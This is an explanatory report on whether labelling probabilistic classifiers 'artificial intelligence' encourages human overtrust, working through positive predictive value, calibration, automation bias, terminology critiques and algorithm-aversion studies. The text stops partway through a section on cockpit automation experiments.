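# Does calling probabilistic classifiers "artificial intelligence" encourage overtrust, and which labelling or disclosure rules could counter it?

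## What a probabilistic classifier reports, and what it means to overtrust it

A probabilistic classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories by computing a probability, or some other score, from data. Hospitals use such programs to pick out patients who may have a disease, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, police forces to compare a photograph with a database of faces, and employers to sort job applications. Developers often sell these tools as "artificial intelligence" (AI). Critics think the name leads operators, meaning the doctors, judges or police officers who act on the output, to trust it more than its error rate warrants. Others think the name has little effect, or even makes people warier. They would rather have developers publish error rates or governments regulate the tools' design and use.

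Judging between these views requires knowing what the classifier's number means, because people can misread it badly even when the system isn't called "artificial intelligence".

### From data to a flag

A developer starts with past cases whose outcomes are already on record: some thousands of former patients, say, each with an age, a blood pressure, a set of laboratory results and a note of whether the patient turned out to have the disease. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods, the program multiplies each fact about the patient by its weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

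score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the facts and the b's are the weights. A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of them and may have millions of weights, but a network built for this job produces the same kind of output. For a new patient, the program calculates a number such as 0.12.

To turn this score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case. This patient is flagged at a threshold of 0.10 but not at 0.15, although the patient and the computation are the same. A lower threshold catches more people who have the disease but also flags more people who don't, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake would be, which the data don't determine.

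Some tools show the operator only the result of applying the cut-off, as a word or a coloured box. Others show a number. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, a study of teachers reading reports from software that detects machine-written text, gives the example "AI content: 87%". Such a figure looks exact even to teachers who know that the detectors make mistakes. It also doesn't show whether 87% is the probability that a machine wrote the essay or the share of the essay that a machine wrote.

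### One tool, 10,000 people

Suppose a screening tool checks 10,000 people for a condition that 100 of them have. The base rate, the share of people who have the condition, is 1%. The tool flags 90 of the 100 people with the condition and 891 of the 9,900 without it.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 891 | 981 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,009 | 9,019 |
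| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Two of the standard measures run down the columns of this table. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unaffected people whom it flags anyway:

sensitivity = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

false positive rate = 891 ÷ 9,900 = 9%

The operator, who has a flagged person in the room and wants to know whether that person has the condition, needs a figure that runs along the top row. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that truly have the condition:

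positive predictive value = 90 ÷ 981 ≈ 9%

The same result follows from the three rates alone, by Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

= (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

So about ten in every eleven flags are false alarms. There are so many more unaffected people than affected people that 9% of the unaffected outnumber 90% of the affected.

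Doctors get this wrong too. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) gave 160 gynaecologists these same three rates, attached to a mammogram, and asked how likely it was that a woman with a positive result had breast cancer. Sixty per cent answered 80% to 90%, apparently mistaking the chance of a positive result given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive result. Another 19% answered 1%, which is the base rate and ignores the test result. The question had nothing to do with AI, so the name cannot explain these errors. An experiment can therefore attribute overtrust to the label only if it finds more overtrust than this confusion already produces.

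As a remedy, Gigerenzer recommends counting people instead of combining percentages, as the table above does. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested this on 577 medical students. About a third solved a problem of this type when it came in percentages, and 68% solved one that came in counts. After an hour's training, the figures were 64% and 89%. However, the percentage problem was about poisonous mushrooms and the counting problem was about members of a choir, so one may have been easier for reasons other than the format. Other groups do far worse. A meta-analysis of 35 studies, summarised in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, found that counts raised the success rate from 4% to about 24%, which still left most people with the wrong answer.

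### Four descriptions of the same tool

A developer could advertise this tool as "90% accurate". Its sensitivity is 90%, and it classifies about 91% of all 10,000 people correctly ((90 + 9,009) ÷ 10,000). The 91% figure makes the tool look better than it is, because a program that never flagged anybody would classify 9,900 of the 10,000 correctly and so be 99% accurate.

The screen might instead show "high risk" beside a flagged name. That wording is also defensible, because a flagged person is about nine times as likely to have the condition as the average person in the group, and about 80 times as likely as a person without a flag. If the tool compared faces, the screen might show "match", which would mean only that the score had cleared the threshold. With these error rates, most matches would be the wrong person. Or the developer could write that 9 in 100 flags are correct. All four descriptions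 are consistent with the same table, but only the last gives the operator the positive predictive value.

A tool with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. If the next step is a cheap and harmless second test, it may be worth giving that test to 981 people to find 90 of the 100 cases. But if the next step is an arrest, probably no one who had seen those odds written down would accept them.

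The figure also changes with the setting. Suppose a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the condition adopts the tool, and its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. Of every 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the condition. The tool flags 900 of them and 810 patients without it, so 53% of flags are correct. If a developer publishes a single positive predictive value without the base rate behind it, that value may be wrong for the next buyer.

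Calibration is a property of the scores themselves, before any threshold. A classifier is calibrated if, of the cases given a score of p, a share p turn out positive:

P(condition | score = p) = p

If scores are calibrated, about 200 of 1,000 people with a score of 0.20 should have the condition. The average calibrated score in a group equals the share of that group with the condition, so if the screening tool is calibrated, the average score among its 981 flagged people must be about 0.09. An operator who saw only "high risk" would not know that the scores were mostly low. A program can be calibrated without being useful, though. If it gave all 10,000 people a score of 0.01, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between any of them.

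### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Overtrust is trust higher than the system's performance warrants, as when an operator believes that nine in ten of the screening tool's flags are right. That operator may or may not make worse decisions, because trust is different from reliance, which is how far a person's decisions follow the system's output. Researchers measure reliance by watching what people do.

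The distinction goes back at least to Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that drew on research about pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. They place trust and reliance at different points on a chain. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour, with room for other things to intervene on the way. An operator may trust an aid and lack the time to switch it on. Lee and See give cases of failure in both directions: the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them. (They also write of "calibration", but mean the fit between a person's trust and a machine's abilities. A classifier can be well calibrated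 while its users' trust is nowhere near the mark.)

People's stated trust in a system can differ from how they act on its output. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) cite several experiments that found such a difference, and point out that a radiographer's diagnosis matters more to a patient with a suspected tumour than the radiographer's opinion of the software. Raees and Papangelis (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026) note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A survey in which the word "AI" raised trust would therefore support at most part of the critics' case, because it would not show that people also relied on the system more.

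Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments, show that researchers count them in different ways. If a person gives a wrong answer, then sees the tool give the same wrong answer and sticks with it, the traditional method counts this as overreliance. A newer method excludes the case because the person may have been wrong independently. It covers cases where one of the two was right at the start, and measures whether the person's final answer was right.

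Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a more basic objection, that "overreliance" and "underreliance" are both defined by how a decision turned out. Suppose a person and a tool disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the tool is right in 80 of them. If nothing about the individual cases shows which 80, the best policy is to follow the tool every time, even though this produces 20 instances of "overreliance". If the person instead follows the tool in 80 of the cases, picked at random, the expected score drops from 80 right answers to 68. By the usual count, the person has then overrelied 16 times and underrelied 16 times, although the actual mistake was following the tool too seldom.

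Guo and colleagues propose defining the level of reliance as the probability that a person takes the tool's recommendation when the two disagree. They would call it overreliance only if that probability is higher than a perfectly rational decision-maker's would be. They separate the loss from relying too much or too little overall from the loss from relying on the tool in the wrong cases. Their argument seems right, and it is a reason for caution with any headline figure for how often people followed wrong advice. Such figures are still common, and 13 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report them.

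### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two kinds of mistake it causes. A doctor makes an error of commission by starting to treat one of the 891 wrongly flagged people without checking anything else. An error of omission would be sending home one of the 10 people the tool missed, despite visible symptoms, because no alert appeared.

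Romeo and Conti name trust in the machine as one cause, along with mental overload and the difficulty of checking the output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which operators follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The article attributes the strong form to an unwarranted transfer of trust from the operator to the system, and compares the weak form to complacency. If that is correct, a label that inflates trust should do harm mainly through the strong form. A nurse who skips the check because other patients are waiting would probably skip it whatever the tool was called.

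### Weight of advice

When people give an estimate instead of a yes or a no, researchers can measure reliance by degrees. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% from the tool and settles on 32%. The weight of advice is (32 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the tool, and a value of 1 means the doctor adopted its figure. People who overshoot the advice score above 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* puts this at about 6% of cases in the literature and follows the common practice of resetting such values to 1.

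Love and colleagues give 0.3 as the typical average in experiments of this design, the earlier of which mostly used human advisers. People tend to stay closer to their first guess than to the advice. But the average can mislead, because someone who ignores the advice seven times out of ten and adopts it fully the other three also averages 0.3. It also doesn't measure whether moving was wise. The doctor should not have moved upwards at all if 10% of patients like this one have the condition, but should have moved much further if 60% do.

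### Where the name came from

The name "artificial intelligence" first appeared in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a summer workshop based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Their topics included language, abstraction and "neuron nets", forerunners of today's neural networks. According to Sanguinetti, in *Why the Term 'Artificial Intelligence' Is Misleading*, John McCarthy wanted a catchy label that would attract money and set the field apart from cybernetics, and two of the participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, kept calling their work "complex information processing". Prediction from data came to be called AI largely through "machine learning", a term that researchers who saw themselves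 as AI researchers popularised in the 1980s, according to *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025). The label has since spread to data analysis in general, and *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it can cover even fitting a straight line to points by least squares, a method about two hundred years old. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found that definitions of "AI model" from 2016 to 2020 mostly referred to a statistical model with one specific task, and that the meaning then shifted towards general-purpose models. The older use survives, so a buyer today can find "AI" applied both to a logistic regression that screens patients and to a model that holds a conversation and writes software.

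## The case for dropping or restricting the name "artificial intelligence"

AI researchers criticised their field's vocabulary long before anyone sold a risk score as AI. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected that his colleagues assumed what they needed to show when they called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" or a data structure "GOAL". He called such names "wishful mnemonics" (in programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds the reader what a piece of code does). He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding. He warned that a researcher who skips this test "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

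Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics from people who could inspect the program to people who can't. Her examples include an IBM executive who said that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Mitchell argues that even if IBM's scientists know what they mean by this shorthand, the public and the press don't, and that it can shape even the experts' thinking. She also found wishful mnemonics in the names of tests. When a program beat the human score on a "reading comprehension" dataset, a headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, though the dataset tested only a very limited version of that skill.

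Classifier labels such as "high risk" and "match" are also wishful mnemonics in McDermott's sense, because each names what the buyer hopes the score measures. A developer could stop using the term "AI" and still display both labels.

In a 1997 essay, the computer scientist Phil Agre wrote of the "strategic vagueness" of AI vocabulary but denied that it was conscious deception. He argued that this vagueness makes a method seem widely applicable, even when a particular use depends on wildly unreasonable assumptions that the designer may not have noticed making. *wishful mnemonics* (levon003, 2023) sets Agre's essay beside McDermott's.

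### From private complaint to public policy

Michael I. Jordan, a leading researcher in machine learning, extended the complaint to the name of the whole field. Pretz (2021), in *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, reports his view that the systems of the day matched people at low-level pattern recognition but only imitated intelligence at the cognitive level, and could not replace people in many tasks that need reasoning or knowledge of the world. That last claim has dated badly, but the rest is still a fair description of a program that compares faces. Jordan has kept up his objection, though Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, doubts that such frustration does much to displace the term.

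The best-known refusal to use the term came in March 2022, from Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, she announced that the Center would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning", because "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". She based her case on two predictions Alan Turing made in 1950. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which. He also predicted that educated people would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Tucker thought that only the second prediction had come true, and that marketing had brought it about.

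Her main evidence about public beliefs is a 2021 brief from the FrameWorks Institute, which interviewed people about predictive algorithms. Participants talked about giving an algorithm "good data" but didn't seem to see the algorithm itself as something somebody had built, and they thought of its predictions as a kind of divination. This fits the worry about overtrust, but FrameWorks linked divination to the term "predictive algorithms". If people think this way even about a term that dry, dropping "AI" may not change their view.

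Three other critiques ask for less than Tucker does, and none proposes forbidding the term in ordinary speech. The London think tank Chatham House argued in 2023 that using the term at all implies a technology of unlimited potential, since policy documents usually define AI as whatever can do tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence, a definition with no upper bound. It suggested either using more specific words or asking follow-up questions whenever the term comes up, such as who built this AI, whether they built it for this purpose, and whether it exists yet. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) ask scientists and journalists to describe what people use a system to do, and to say what it is "good for" instead of "good at", since the latter implies that the system has skills. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*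 (2026) is about the wording of statutes.

### How a name could lead to an unchecked flag

Critics rarely set out the whole causal chain in one place, but *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) comes close. It lists misplaced trust and overreliance among the risks of anthropomorphic language (wording that gives a system human traits). It also describes a spillover effect, in which people who see that a system is good at finding patterns assume it must also be good at complex decisions.

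Suppose a hospital buys the screening tool that flags 981 of 10,000 people, 90 of them correctly, and a nurse hears that the hospital now has an artificial intelligence. The word "intelligence" suggests that the program understands something about illness, so the nurse infers that it is generally competent and expects it to notice whatever a good doctor would, including things nobody designed it to handle. The nurse takes "high risk" beside a name as a judgement about that patient, although it means only that a weighted sum of some recorded facts was above the threshold. Because the nurse thinks the program has already reviewed the case competently, the nurse doesn't review it again.

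Mistaking the score for a judgement probably causes most of the harm. Suppose an operation last week explains the patient's odd laboratory result. The formula doesn't include the operation, so the score can't reflect it. A nurse who thinks of the flag as a weighted sum has a reason to look for such facts, but one who thinks of it as a judgement has a reason not to, since anyone judging the case would surely have known about the operation.

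Researchers can test nearly all of this by randomly assigning people to two groups and describing the same tool to one as AI and to the other as a statistical model. They can ask both groups what else the tool could do, to see whether the name makes people infer general competence. They can also ask whether the tool took the patient's operation last week into account, to see whether people mistake a score for a judgement. To measure checking, they can log how often each group opens the patient's record before acting. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". That supports the claim that the name suggests competence, but doesn't show whether people check the record less often. Inie and colleagues' experiment, which varied human-like wording in product descriptions,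 found no overall difference in trust.

An effect can also shrink on its way down the chain. Suppose the name leads 40% of nurses to credit the tool with a general competence they would not otherwise have seen in it, half of those therefore take its flags for judgements, and half of those stop checking. The name has then changed the behaviour of one nurse in ten:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10

A study needs nearly 400 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who check. A small study that finds no change in checking is therefore weak evidence against the critics. A large effect on a trust questionnaire does not support them much either.

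Tucker's version of the claim is harder to test because it concerns how a whole society has learned to talk. People come to an experiment after years of films and headlines about AI, and calling a tool a "statistical model" for ten minutes won't undo that. If the experiment finds no effect, a critic can answer that people had already learned to overtrust AI, which may be true. But that answer also implies that relabelling one hospital's software would make little difference, and that a change in public language would take years to work.

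### Who chose the threshold

A second complaint is that the name hides who is responsible. "The AI flagged her" and "the hospital flagged everyone who scored above 0.10" can describe the same event, but only the second sentence names someone who can be challenged. Brookings finds the first kind of wording in legislation, where tools "make" consequential decisions. It points out that people choose the training data, the objective and the threshold, and decide whether to use the output at all. Human-like verbs also make poor specifications. A regulator can't test a contract's claim that a system can "see an apple" unless the contract sets the image conditions, a performance threshold and a tolerance for error.

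This complaint is stronger than the argument about trust because it doesn't depend on overtrust. It would still hold if an experiment showed that the name had no effect on operators. An agency could avoid blame by using a tool that everybody distrusts, so long as nobody could work out who was responsible for it.

It is less clear how much of the evasion comes from the name. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) cites four reasons from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum why software obscures accountability: many people have a hand in building, buying and using it; its licences deny liability; everyone accepts bugs as normal; and people tend to blame the computer, as the nearest cause of the trouble. Nissenbaum published this list in 1996, and all four reasons apply to ordinary software such as a payroll program. Calling a program "intelligent" plausibly makes people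 more likely to blame the computer, but it has no obvious bearing on the other three reasons.

Bender thinks marketing these systems as AI aggravates the problem, because it suggests a machine that could replace human judgement and perhaps even answer for its decisions. She gives the example of Albania's prime minister, who announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. She argues that if awarding a tender takes judgement, the elected politicians are shirking a duty. But people don't always blame the machine. Bender also cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to an accident, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, takes the blame and so protects the organisation that built or deployed the system. A nurse who acted on a wrong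 flag could be blamed in the same way.

For statutes, Brookings recommends verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", reserving "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. It also recommends that lawmakers name the parties, replacing "AI verifies identity" with a statement that a particular contractor runs a particular developer's face-matching algorithm at a defined threshold. It expects improvement only "at the margin", which seems about right. Brookings notes that many state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor. A clear duty on a named party would bind that party even in a statute full of human-like verbs. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, think wording matters more. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, they argue that human-like language about chatbots,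 made worse by the habit of calling everything "AI", lets large technology companies control the debate over regulation.

### Borrowed reputation

The name also puts a narrow classifier in the same category as much more capable systems, and Bender describes how this helps to sell products. Chatbots write fluent text, and readers make sense of text by imagining a mind behind it. People already did this in 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned its users' statements back into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Many products sold as AI contain no language model, but the shared name lets salespeople "borrow the effect".

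Labelling modest, useful work "AI" can also lend credibility to unrelated systems. In *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), Bender gave the example of a professor who was using statistical modelling to improve hearing aids, and whose university publicised the work as AI. She argued that a newspaper reader who saw the story would find it easier to believe that "AI" could also run government services, although the two have only the name in common.

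A start-up called Predictim shows what the borrowing might look like with a real classifier. It offered parents "advanced artificial intelligence" that scanned babysitters' social media posts and gave each sitter a risk score for such things as bullying and "attitude". AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*, a web page titled after the misconception it disputes, describes the product as language and image software that can't detect irony, applied to patchy data to make serious accusations. That description makes the product sound less impressive, as intended, but the page's trusting parent is hypothetical, and it cites no survey of what Predictim's customers believed. The company folded after public criticism, so the name didn't protect it once people looked closely.

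The name "AI" can also impress governments. Chatham House quotes a national strategy that proposed requiring "AI-based solutions" in the specifications of other publicly financed investments. Under such a rule, a logistic regression could qualify for public money only because its developer called it AI.

Many of these critics combine the point about borrowing with the claim that no AI system is really capable. Bender writes that none of the technologies sold as AI live up to the name. In 2023, Chatham House held that AI had imitated only narrow facets of human intelligence. This claim is now outdated, since the best systems of 2026 write working software and prove new theorems. A reader who has watched one do so may reasonably conclude that the critics were wrong, and dismiss the rest of their argument too.

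Calling a classifier "artificial intelligence" can encourage overtrust even if AI's reputation is deserved, because that reputation comes from a different system. Suppose a nurse has never seen error rates for a screening tool and guesses at its reliability from experience with a chatbot. If the chatbot is right seven times in ten, the nurse expects about 70% of the tool's flags to be right. The true figure is 9%, so the guess is 61 points too high. If next year's chatbot is right 95% of the time and the nurse's guess rises to match, the error grows to 86 points, even though the screening tool hasn't changed. On this account, overtrust in old classifiers should get worse as the best AI gets better. The same reasoning supports Chatham House's 2023 remark that success at chess or protein design doesn't prove that AI will succeed in other domains or where safety is at stake.

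This is the strongest version of the case for restricting the name, and it doesn't require critics to belittle each new model. If people judge a classifier by the reputation of AI in general, the label should raise trust among those who admire chatbots and lower it among those who have caught one inventing facts. The average effect could then be zero or negative, even if everyone judged the classifier this way. An experiment could test this by showing some participants an impressive chatbot and others one that makes mistakes, then giving everyone the same risk score, labelled "AI" for half of each group. If the critics are right, the demonstration should affect trust in the score more when it is labelled "AI".

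### What to call it instead

Several proposed replacements refer to statistics. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested "applied statistics", according to IAI's *AI is not intelligent*. In a remark that Willison quotes on his weblog, Chiang agrees with whoever first defined artificial intelligence as "a poor choice of words in 1954". Bender prefers "statistical modeling" for scientific work. The computer scientist Jeffrey Bigham wondered whether the hype would go away if people spoke of "statistical pattern recognition". Giacomo (2019), writing to an Italian mailing list, called that suggestion not bad but offered "statistical function guess" as more precise. The word "statistics" is useful because most people have already learned to be a little suspicious of it. Whiteley (2023), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is a misnomer*, gives the example of the significant correlation between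 stork migration and the human birth rate in Europe, which an algorithm searching for predictors might well add to its model. A nurse who knows this example can ask whether a risk score relies on a similar correlation.

| Term | What it tells a user | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Statistical model", "applied statistics" | The output is an estimate from past data | Who acts on the estimate, and what happens then |
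| "Automated decision system" | The output may change what happens to somebody | That the output may be only a probability, and that a person may still decide |
| "Probabilistic automation" | A machine does a task and may get it wrong | Whether the task is scoring patients or writing essays |
| "SALAMI" | Nothing, until somebody spells it out | Almost everything |
| A description of the particular tool | What goes in, what comes out, who made it and who uses it | The error rate, unless the writer adds it |

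"Automated decision system" draws attention to the person whom the decision is about, which may explain its appeal to lawyers. (Colorado and California law use a similar term, "automated decision-making technology".) AI Myths says the term also prompts healthy doubt, since people are bad at predicting, for example, whether a couple will get on, and it isn't clear why an automated system should do better. But the term fits classifiers only loosely, because it also covers systems that need not involve any probability. The AI Now Institute, a research group whose definition AI Myths reproduces, gives the example of a program that assigns pupils to schools from their stated preferences. The term also attributes decisions to the machine, which Brookings warns against. Few users will read the details of AI Now's definition, which make people responsible for what goes into the system, how an organisation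 uses it and how they interpret the results.

Inie and colleagues use "probabilistic automation" for systems built on statistical analysis of large datasets, because they find that discussion improves when people talk about automating specific tasks. It is the only one of the short terms that conveys both that the output is uncertain and that a machine is doing something a person might have done. It is an awkward name for a screening tool that only gives a score to a nurse, who makes the decision. A bigger problem is that Bender and Inie also apply it to chatbots. If everyone adopted the term, the hospital's regression and the latest chatbot would again share a name, and within a few years people could presumably go back to judging the regression by the chatbot's reputation.

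Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist, proposed the name "SALAMI" (Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences) in November 2019 to avoid what he saw as the bias built into "AI". Like "G0034" for McDermott's loop, the joke name doesn't suggest understanding, so whoever sells the technology has to explain what it does. The full name is less neutral. On the same mailing list, Giacomo (2019) complained that "learning" was still too anthropomorphic and proposed keeping the acronym but changing its expansion to "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences".

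Tucker's Center chose no substitute term. Its writers commit to describing as specifically as they can what a technology is and how it works, admitting what they can't find out because a company or government keeps it secret, naming the companies behind the product, and attributing actions to people rather than to the technology. Under these rules, the hospital's artificial intelligence might become "a program that computes a score from a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results; the hospital flags patients who score above 0.10, and the developer has not told us how it set the weights". This description is far better than any of the short names, but far too long for a button or a headline. A hospital could also follow all of Tucker's guidelines without telling the nurse that only 9 flags in 100 are right.

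## The case that the name is not the cause

If a hospital stopped calling its screening tool "artificial intelligence", its nurses might follow just as many wrong flags as before. Most of the evidence for this comes from psychologists who studied how people use machines and weren't particularly interested in the name.

### An ordinary category

The simplest defence of the name is that it is established. Researchers have called their field AI since 1955, and it has long included statistical classifiers. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any machine that uses an algorithm or statistical model for tasks that usually require human intelligence, which it calls a typical understanding. By that definition, a logistic regression that screens patients is AI, and a developer who sells it as AI isn't misleading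 anybody. On this view, users read the name as a category and don't take "intelligence" literally, just as they don't expect a computer's "memory" to work like a person's.

Some people defend human terms for AI more broadly because they think official language should match the public's. In *The Ethics of Terminology*, Deroy (2023) attributes a similar view to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and compares it with the official practice of treating wine separately from "drugs". Deroy accepts that a familiar but imprecise word can be justified if it makes communication easier and benefits the audience. But for AI the argument would work only if people thought of AI as human, and the evidence on that is mixed. Participants in some experiments explained the behaviour of robots and people with the same concepts, while those in others stopped cooperating with a partner when they knew it was a bot.

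Deroy suggests that people only half understand what they believe about AI, much as someone may believe that dead spirits watch the living although spirits have no eyes. A person can accept that a driverless car made a mistake, that only beings with intentions make mistakes, and that the car has no intentions, without noticing that these beliefs conflict. If that is right, what people say about the name is poor evidence of how it affects them. A nurse could sincerely tell a researcher that the screening tool understands nothing about illness, and still not open a patient's record because the tool had already "looked at" the case.

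The comparison with computer memory also has a weakness. Everett and colleagues cite linguistic research in which people who met a familiar word in an unconventional use carried over features of its main meaning. "Memory" is now a conventional term for a component with one function and a stated capacity, whereas "AI" covers both the regression and the chatbot. Even a nurse who reads "AI" purely as a category can draw conclusions about one member from another, and the argument about borrowed reputation depends only on that. Established usage is therefore a better defence against McDermott's complaint about wishful names than against the argument about borrowed reputation.

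### Distrust of AI

The label may also work as a warning. Everett and colleagues cite a worldwide survey of 48,340 people in which fewer than half said they were willing to trust AI. If most operators are already wary, calling a tool "AI" might make them check its output more.

Research on "algorithm aversion" seems to support this. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done from their application data. They chose whether to earn money from their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results. The model forecast better than the participants in this experiment and in four similar ones, but people who had seen it perform, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it. In the four experiments that varied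 what people saw, seeing the model's mistakes always lowered confidence in the model, while seeing people's larger mistakes lowered confidence in people in only one. The paper concludes that wherever errors are likely, "people will be biased against algorithms".

A nurse who finds that ten of every eleven flags are false alarms should quickly lose confidence in them. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect it, and that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering the base rate. On this account, any overtrust the name creates should disappear with experience.

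That correction depends on feedback, which many operators never get. A judge who detains a defendant can't find out whether the defendant would have been arrested again, and an employer doesn't see how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves expect people to use algorithms more willingly when they can't see the errors.

Feedback may also correct beliefs only in part. In the admissions experiment, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that 47% of the model's would fall within five percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen the model's results guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%, so they still overtrusted the model, even though people who had seen it perform mostly bet against it. They overestimated themselves even more, expecting 33% of their own forecasts to be that close when people in the experiment managed about 14%. "Aversion"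 here means preferring a worse forecaster, which people can do while still overestimating the model.

The participants knew the tool as a "statistical model", so these results also can't show that the word "AI" adds any caution. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This suggests that lack of control over the output is one cause of the reluctance, and a hospital can give users more control without renaming the tool.

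Distrust does not guarantee careful use either. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. If distrust does change behaviour, it may lead people to reject good advice as readily as bad. A nurse who ignores a third of the screening tool's flags at random will miss about 30 of the 90 patients it correctly found.

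### Cockpits and control rooms

People overrelied on machines long before classifiers were sold as "AI". The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, followed a navigation system with no impressive name off course for a day. Parasuraman and Riley called such overreliance "misuse" of automation, and traced poor monitoring to workload, the equipment's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displayed its state.

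The clearest evidence comes from experiments in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. Half had an "Automated Monitoring Aid", which announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid might not be.

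Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them, or about two thirds, although the correct information was on the same screen. They did this while underestimating the aid. On average they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their trust was too low and their reliance on the wrong instructions was high, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the problem. (The aid was still useful overall: students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and the others to about 84.)

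Responsibility seems to be part of the explanation. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that, in simulated flights, airline pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But holding pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, so conscientious pilots may simply both feel accountable and check more.

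Some obvious remedies also failed. In a second experiment by Skitka, adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference, and telling students that they must check the aid did not reliably help. Training them about the tendency to overrely on such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

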